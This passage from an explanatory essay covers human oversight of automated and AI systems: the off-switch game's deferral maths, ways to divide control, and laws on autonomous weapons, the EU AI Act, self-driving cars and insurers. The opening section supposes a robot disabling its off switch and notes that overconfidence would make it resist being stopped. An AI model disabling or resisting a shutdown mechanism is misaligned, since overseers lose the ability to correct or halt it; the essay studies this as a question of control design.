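Suppose the robot puts a 60 per cent chance on the action being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance on −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person always chooses correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot gains 4 by letting her stop it, because it learns from her choice whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the person is perfectly rational, and strictly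 better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that was certain of the action's value, *U*, would gain nothing by waiting.

Human error weakens the result. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *ε*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*ε*, so it beats acting at once only if she errs less than 40 per cent of the time. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, she must err less than 5 per cent of the time. With these symmetrical payoffs, the robot gains by waiting only when she is less likely to be wrong than it is. The off-switch game is in effect the review test carried out by the machine, and the review test gives the same condition when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and delay does no harm.

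Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other options, is

Δ = *σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *C*.

*R* measures how strongly the person's choice responds to the true value of the action, and *C* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's good judgement. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool by himself. The car has little doubt about what to do, and the toddler has little idea when to stop it, so it would be irresponsible to show him an off switch.

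A machine made as uncertain as possible would always defer, but it would be of little use. In simulations, the robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and uncertainty beyond that reduced its performance more when it had many actions to choose from. Overconfidence, which makes selective deferral fail, would also make this robot hard to correct, because it would have no reason to accept being stopped.

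*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, because the original assumptions about both were usually unrealistic. Other limits remain. In the original game, the person is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this from another source, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. The game also includes only the robot and the person it serves, so the people at whom an officer aims a weapon would count only as far as the officer cared about them.

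### Four ways to divide control

In both the test and the game, a person decides one case at a time. People can also keep a veto, set limits beforehand, or give a machine more freedom as its record improves.

One common proposal is to match control to the stakes. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) would give AI full authority over low-risk tasks, have people supervise moderate-risk ones, and leave the final decision to people in high-risk ones such as robotic surgery and autonomous weapons. But multiplying *E*, *V* and *D* by 1,000 doesn't change the result of the review test. A defibrillator's decisions are as high-risk as any, and requiring a doctor's approval would kill patients. High stakes justify spending more on reviewers and on measuring how well they do. Whether the reviewers help depends more on which mistake is worse, how much time there is, and whether people can undo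 and count the mistakes.

Requiring a person to approve each case suits tasks in which doing nothing is safe for the moment. An officer who wrongly refuses to approve a strike on a building can usually reconsider tomorrow, but nobody can undo a wrongful strike. *V* is then much smaller than *E*, and review helps most in such cases. The officer who approved the target at Minab could probably have delayed the strike without much harm, but lacked the up-to-date evidence needed to catch the error.

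A veto suits tasks in which doing nothing is dangerous but a person has time to notice a mistake. It can easily become a formality. Suppose an operator supervises 20 machines, and each announces an action once a minute and carries it out ten seconds later unless she objects. She has three seconds on average for each decision, and every action she doesn't get to goes ahead. Designers can help by automating only steps that people can reverse. In June 1980, for example, the bomber crews who started their engines on a false warning could switch them off again.

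Limits on place, time and type of target reduce the harm from errors, and they don't depend on anyone's attention. A limit on the number of actions is especially useful against repeated errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing program that places 40 bad orders before the monthly review because a supplier's web page misled it. If the program had needed permission to continue after every five orders, a person could have stopped it after the first five. Likewise, a limit across a whole fleet could stop 1,000 weapons with the same flaw after the first ten attacks, if the weapons could still communicate and someone examined the results before letting them continue. But limits don't prevent wrong decisions that fall within them.

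Darapaneni and colleagues also offer a formula for how much to review, under which a company should review every action if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it. The formula sensibly treats errors that spread as especially harmful, but it assumes that reviewed actions cause no harm. The review test shows that a reviewer who misses most errors or overrides too many correct decisions can be worse than no reviewer, no matter how much harm is at stake.

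### Extending autonomy in stages

An organisation can first run a machine without letting it act, then have people approve its actions, then give them only a veto, and finally let it act alone within gradually widening limits. Before each move, it needs evidence that the machine is good enough for the next stage. If a machine makes no errors in *n* independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. For the hypothetical reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors and overrides 2 per cent of correct decisions, review stops being worthwhile when the machine's error rate, *p*, falls below 0.33 per cent, if a wrongful override is a tenth as bad as an uncaught error. Showing that the machine had reached that point would take about 900 cases without an error.

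Measuring the rate of rarer errors takes a much longer record. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates are in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so a company would need about 135 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars do better. A large taxi fleet can drive that far. But an army that had used a weapon in 30 attacks without a known error could rule out only error rates above about 10 per cent, and only if investigators had established whom each attack killed.

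The evidence also applies only to the conditions in which it was gathered. A software update, a new city or an enemy who has learned how the weapon works can change the error rate, and the machine may then need to go back to a stage with less autonomy. That is possible only if the organisation has kept enough people who can still do the job.

| Task | Time for a person to decide | Usually the worse mistake | Can people count the errors? | Division of control that fits |
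|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking a heart out of a lethal rhythm | None | Failing to shock | Yes, from recordings | The device acts alone within a doctor's settings |
| Shooting down missiles over an empty sea | Seconds | Failing to fire | Mostly | The gun fires within set limits and the crew has a veto |
| Shooting down missiles among friendly aircraft | Seconds to a minute | Depends on the attack | Partly | Approval when missiles are few, a veto under heavy attack, and strict target criteria in both |
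| Driving a taxi | Often under a second or two | Either | Yes, over many miles | The car drives alone, in areas that grow as evidence accumulates |
| Reading screening mammograms | Days | Missing a cancer | Yes, within about two years | One or two radiologists, depending on the AI's score |
| Striking a building | Usually hours or more | Hitting civilians | Often not | Approval of each target by someone who has checked the evidence |

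The two rows on missile defence could describe the same weapon in different places, so it makes little sense to certify a machine as safe to act alone without specifying where it will be used and for what.

### What the test leaves out

The review test measures only harm, so it leaves out moral objections that do not depend on outcomes. If letting a machine decide that people should die violates their dignity, human review of each decision might be right even where it adds harm. Someone who holds this view can use the test to work out how much harm review adds. For example, if a reviewer catches 10 per cent of errors and each wrongful override is a tenth as bad as an uncaught error, requiring review adds as much harm as about ten uncaught errors in every 10,000 cases. A reviewer who approves nearly everything without looking hardly meets an objection based on dignity.

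The test also compares only two ways of doing a task and assumes the task should be done. For example, a machine might choose targets more accurately without a human reviewer even though the war itself should not be fought.

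## What do laws and military policies require?

Most rules on autonomous systems require some kind of human control, but few require anyone to show that it reduces harm. In California, a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a clinician makes the decision. The European Union will require that people be able to override or stop high-risk AI. American policy requires weapons designers to allow for human judgement, but it doesn't specify when a person must exercise it. A British law will let some cars drive themselves with nobody watching the road. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although governments have discussed one in Geneva for more than a decade.

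### The text agreed in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The experts finished on 5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that their text is non-binding but could lead to treaty negotiations.

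The experts first had to settle which weapons the text covers. It applies to systems that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, but not if people have already chosen the "specific group of targets". Several countries wanted "group of specific targets" instead, according to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a Korean account by a campaigner who attended. Pakistan feared that a "specific group" could mean everyone who fits a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons. A machine that chose its own targets from such a group would then fall outside the definition.

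Pakistan and its allies lost, but the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave a narrower reading of the phrase. According to a United Nations transcript, he said it means targets the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The definition still covers a machine that chooses from a whole class of targets. On this reading, a drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot has marked would probably fall outside the definition, while the radar-hunting Harpy would fall inside it. But the chair's explanation isn't part of the text, so a government could later argue for a looser reading.

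The wording on human control also changed in the last week. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' working draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The final version puts control first and human judgement second, an order that the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported. Egypt objected that a government might then claim to comply by fitting a machine with a safety device. In response, Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence requiring people to judge what measures are needed to comply with humanitarian law, and to carry them out, however control is exercised. OhmyNews gives the examples of limiting where and when a drone may operate, or ensuring that someone can stop it if civilians appear.

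The text therefore does not require people to approve each attack or to be able to stop every weapon at any time. A commander could meet it by setting suitable limits beforehand, much as Wood recommends. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair had asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant, direct human control or create a new legal standard.

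Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the text's recognition that human control and judgement are necessary, but lists what Russia, the United States and others removed or weakened. They removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to a weapon's predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC (2026) had praised the draft's requirements on those four qualities because they supported the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

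In den Bosch told governments a week later that the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. But the deletions make that requirement harder to enforce. A commander can't decide how tightly to limit the area where a weapon operates without knowing how reliably it distinguishes a tank from a bulldozer. If the text doesn't explicitly require reliability, a government has less reason to produce reliability figures.

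### Five votes against and two more years of talks

On 29 October 2026, the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling for the experts' work to advance to negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for it, nine abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

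The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's resolutions in December. It adopted other disarmament texts on 3 December, including the one reported in Jiji Press' *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, but news reports from around that date do not seem to mention a vote on autonomous weapons. Such a vote would not oblige any country to negotiate.

The decision was up to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots'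 pact*.

The outcome was a new mandate for the experts in 2027 and 2028. They will keep developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 they are due to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument "is still open", according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that had supported a treaty at the conference. The number of supporters makes little difference while the experts must agree by consensus, because any one of them could again refuse in 2028.

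### A treaty or guidelines?

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law leaves too much to each government's interpretation. Austria told the preparatory meeting in September that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and that countries need a protocol to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. In a joint statement before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots said the rules must come before these weapons become established in military practice (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

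A treaty could also make it easier for an army to keep requiring human approval when approval is slow. A commander who expects the enemy to attack without approval has a reason to do the same, and a common rule would weaken that reason if each side believed the other was following it. They might not believe it, since identical drones can run different software and wreckage rarely reveals whether a person approved the attack. But a rule can be useful without inspections. In 1995 the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and that protocol has no inspections, though armies probably found blinding lasers easier to give up than they would autonomous weapons.

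Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts human control as an important way to obey the law but wants each country to decide what form that control takes. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians in some circumstances. Some supporters of new rules do not reject that possibility. In an earlier resolution, 80/57, the UN General Assembly recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians and reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

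The United States shares much of this position. American officials have argued that the law of war does not itself require human control, which is only one way to ensure that attacks are lawful. If a missile's guidance hits the right building more often than a gunner does, a rule that favoured the gunner would lead to more deaths. The United States therefore prefers voluntary guidelines, such as the political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023, which dozens of countries have endorsed. The declaration commits these countries to train personnel to understand a system's limits, and to keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

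In principle, governments can put more detail into guidelines than into a treaty, because they risk less by agreeing, and they can revise guidelines as the technology changes. The September text is poor evidence that guidelines will be more detailed, because the United States wanted looser wording on human judgement and the references to reliability disappeared, even though the text was non-binding. Guidelines also restrain only governments that are willing to follow them, and a government can withdraw its own at any time.

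### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but the United States has explained elsewhere that the right level depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings, and that more human involvement is not always better. For example, a commander might use her judgement to choose the area, the time and the type of target, and then leave the choice of individual targets to the machine.

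The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, although people often say it does, and it doesn't prohibit weapons with the human out of the loop. Its more concrete requirements concern design and testing. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or seek further instructions from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch functions on and off by clear procedures.

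Senior officials also have to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks on bases and ships. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The officials approve a type of weapon, not individual attacks. An order in June 2026 reportedly gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so some of these requirements may have changed since then.

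The directive covers weapons, so it has little bearing on software such as Maven, which proposes targets to people. Targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, governs that work. American doctrine has long included two checks on a planned target. In vetting, analysts assess whether the intelligence about the target is accurate, a check meant to catch mistakes like the one at Minab. In validation, staff confirm that attacking the target would be lawful and serve the commander's aims.

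Military doctrine guides commanders but leaves them discretion, and it doesn't have the force of a statute. The Pentagon told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that assurance doesn't specify which decisions are critical or what the human must check. If a rule requires only that somebody validate each target, an analyst could comply by spending either an hour or 20 seconds on the evidence.

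### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A public dispute over the looseness of the American rules arose in early 2026. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a contract with the Pentagon but did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human in the loop. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose.

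In a February statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the best current AI was not reliable enough to run them and the necessary safeguards did not exist. He said that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a supplier decide how the armed forces may use something they have bought. In its view, elected leaders and the law should set the limits, and an officer in a crisis should not have to wonder whether a company will consider an operation acceptable. Someone who supports strict limits on autonomous weapons could agree, because a company answers to its owners and can change its terms at any time.

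If the Pentagon really had no interest in such weapons, Anthropic's restriction would have made little difference to it for now. The disagreement was partly about future use, because the directive permits what Anthropic's terms forbade, and officials can change the directive without asking Congress. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The wording OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That protection therefore depends on department policy, which requires an appropriate level of human judgement for autonomous weapons.

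On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered that case. Neither ruling settled whether a supplier should set such limits, because the suits concerned the government's power to retaliate. The Pentagon remained free to buy from other suppliers.

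### Who decides on a nuclear launch

The use of nuclear weapons is the only decision that major powers have publicly agreed people should keep. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. This amounts to requiring a human in the loop for a launch. Their statement is political, with no means of verification and no penalty for breaking it.

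The statement also doesn't cover most of what can go wrong before that decision. In the false alarms of 1980 and 1983, people kept control of the decision, but machines falsely reported an attack. The United States, Britain and France had already committed more broadly in 2022 to maintaining human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends this commitment to warning systems. But it doesn't specify what an officer should do when she distrusts the information on a screen, which was the difficulty in 1980.

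Congress took a similar position in a December 2024 defence law, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The law also states that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities, which matters because a forged or garbled order could be as dangerous as a false warning.

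The most recent call for human control came on 4 December 2026, from the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that they urged nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. This call covers more of the problem than the Lima statement does, but the governments that would have to act on it, the nine that have or are believed to have nuclear weapons, all boycotted the meeting.

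### The European Union's stop button

Civilian rules tend to be more specific about what a supervisor should be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for emergency calls and for deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely with a button or something similar. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

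Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires that supervisors be able to override and stop a system. They don't have to approve every case, and the oversight measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. That flexibility is sensible, because a nurse can reconsider the order of patients in a waiting room, but nobody could usefully approve decisions that a machine has to make in a fraction of a second. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle-approval law.

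The Act makes human approval compulsory in one area, the remote identification of people, for instance by matching a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. If each of them wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9 per cent. If both find the same faces hard to tell apart, the figure could be close to 30 per cent. In a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews were no better than individuals at resisting a machine's wrong instructions, but those crews worked together, whereas the Act requires separate checks.

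Article 14 also requires suppliers to enable supervisors to stay aware of automation bias. The experimental evidence suggests awareness won't be enough, because training about the bias did little to stop people from missing problems that the machine hadn't flagged. A warning on the screen could meet this requirement, but hospital staff could still miss patients whom the software wrongly ranked as safe.

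None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Article 14 therefore does not apply while an army uses a system to choose targets, though the Act can apply if the system later goes to a police force for civilian work.

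### Driving without a supervisor

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle drives itself only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or the road in order to intervene immediately. To be authorised, it must do this safely and legally. A car that depends on an alert person, as Uber's did in Tempe, would therefore not qualify as self-driving.

The Act requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and at improving road safety overall. The "careful and competent" standard is harder to meet, and to measure, than the average-driver benchmark used in most of the Waymo studies. Ministers must also monitor how the vehicles perform on the road and publish reports.

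Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", someone able to drive who may have to take over. While the car drives itself, this person is generally not criminally liable for how it drives. If the car needs to hand over control, it must give a warning the user can notice and enough time to prepare. A user who ignores the warning can become liable once that time has passed, and the car must be able to cope safely if nobody takes over. Other vehicles will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed company will be responsible for their journeys.

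These rules avoid much of the unfairness that Elish describes, because a company becomes responsible for the driving when the driver no longer controls it. But drivers' skills can still fade. A user who has not driven for months may have enough time to take the wheel but still drive badly, and would then be responsible for it. The Act will also work only as well as its authorisation process, and the government had not yet written many of the detailed rules for that process when Parliament passed the Act. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

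### A clinician for every refusal

Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using software to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed doctor or another competent health professional must make each of these decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software to help with the work and to approve treatment without a clinician.

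This asymmetry fits the review test well. A clinician's time is better spent on refusals, because a wrongful refusal can kill a patient, while a wrongful approval mostly costs money. The main danger is delay, which California already limits by usually giving insurers five working days to decide, or 72 hours when a patient's health is under serious and imminent threat.

The clinician may still do little more than approve the software's answer. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an automated system to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for common procedures. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a case could not have considered the patient's history, so California's rule would make such a refusal unlawful. But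 regulators would have to find out how long the doctor took, and the law sets no minimum time.

The law also requires insurers to review the software's performance and outcomes periodically, and to keep it open to inspection. An insurer could use those reviews to learn how often clinicians overrule the software and how often patients win on appeal. It would be easy to find a clinician who never disagreed with the software even though many of its decisions were overturned on appeal. But the law does not require anyone to measure how many wrongful refusals the clinicians prevent.

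### Requiring supervision and testing it

| Rule | What it requires of people | Main form of control | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts' text, non-binding | Judge which measures the law of war makes necessary, and carry them out | Suitable limits and design | No measure of whether supervision works |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Exercise an appropriate level of judgement | Design, and approval of types of weapon | Realistic tests of the weapon |
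| Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Keep the decision to use them | Approval of each use | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, override and stop the system | Power to stop; two approvals for remote identification | Oversight must be effective, but with no set error rate |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Take over when warned, in some vehicles | Suitable design | Safety of the vehicle, before and after authorisation |
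| California's rule on refusals | Decide on the individual patient's circumstances | Approval of each refusal | Periodic review of the software |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of the machine's errors that a supervisor must catch, or a maximum number of correct decisions that a supervisor may override. The British Act comes closest to testing whether an arrangement saves lives, but it mostly judges how the car drives without a supervisor. California and Directive 3000.09 require checks on the machine, which an insurer or the Pentagon could also use to assess how well people supervise it.

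The EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be effective, and suppliers must test their measures for reducing risk. Regulators could interpret this to include trials that check whether ordinary staff notice planted errors, or they could accept a manual, a training course and a stop button. Until regulators or courts decide, suppliers have little reason to run the more expensive trials.

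Test results also have to reach the people supervising the system, which did not happen with Patriot before the Iraq war. The 2023 directive requires both realistic tests and trained operators, but an army could satisfy each requirement separately and still send out a crew that has never seen the system make a mistake.
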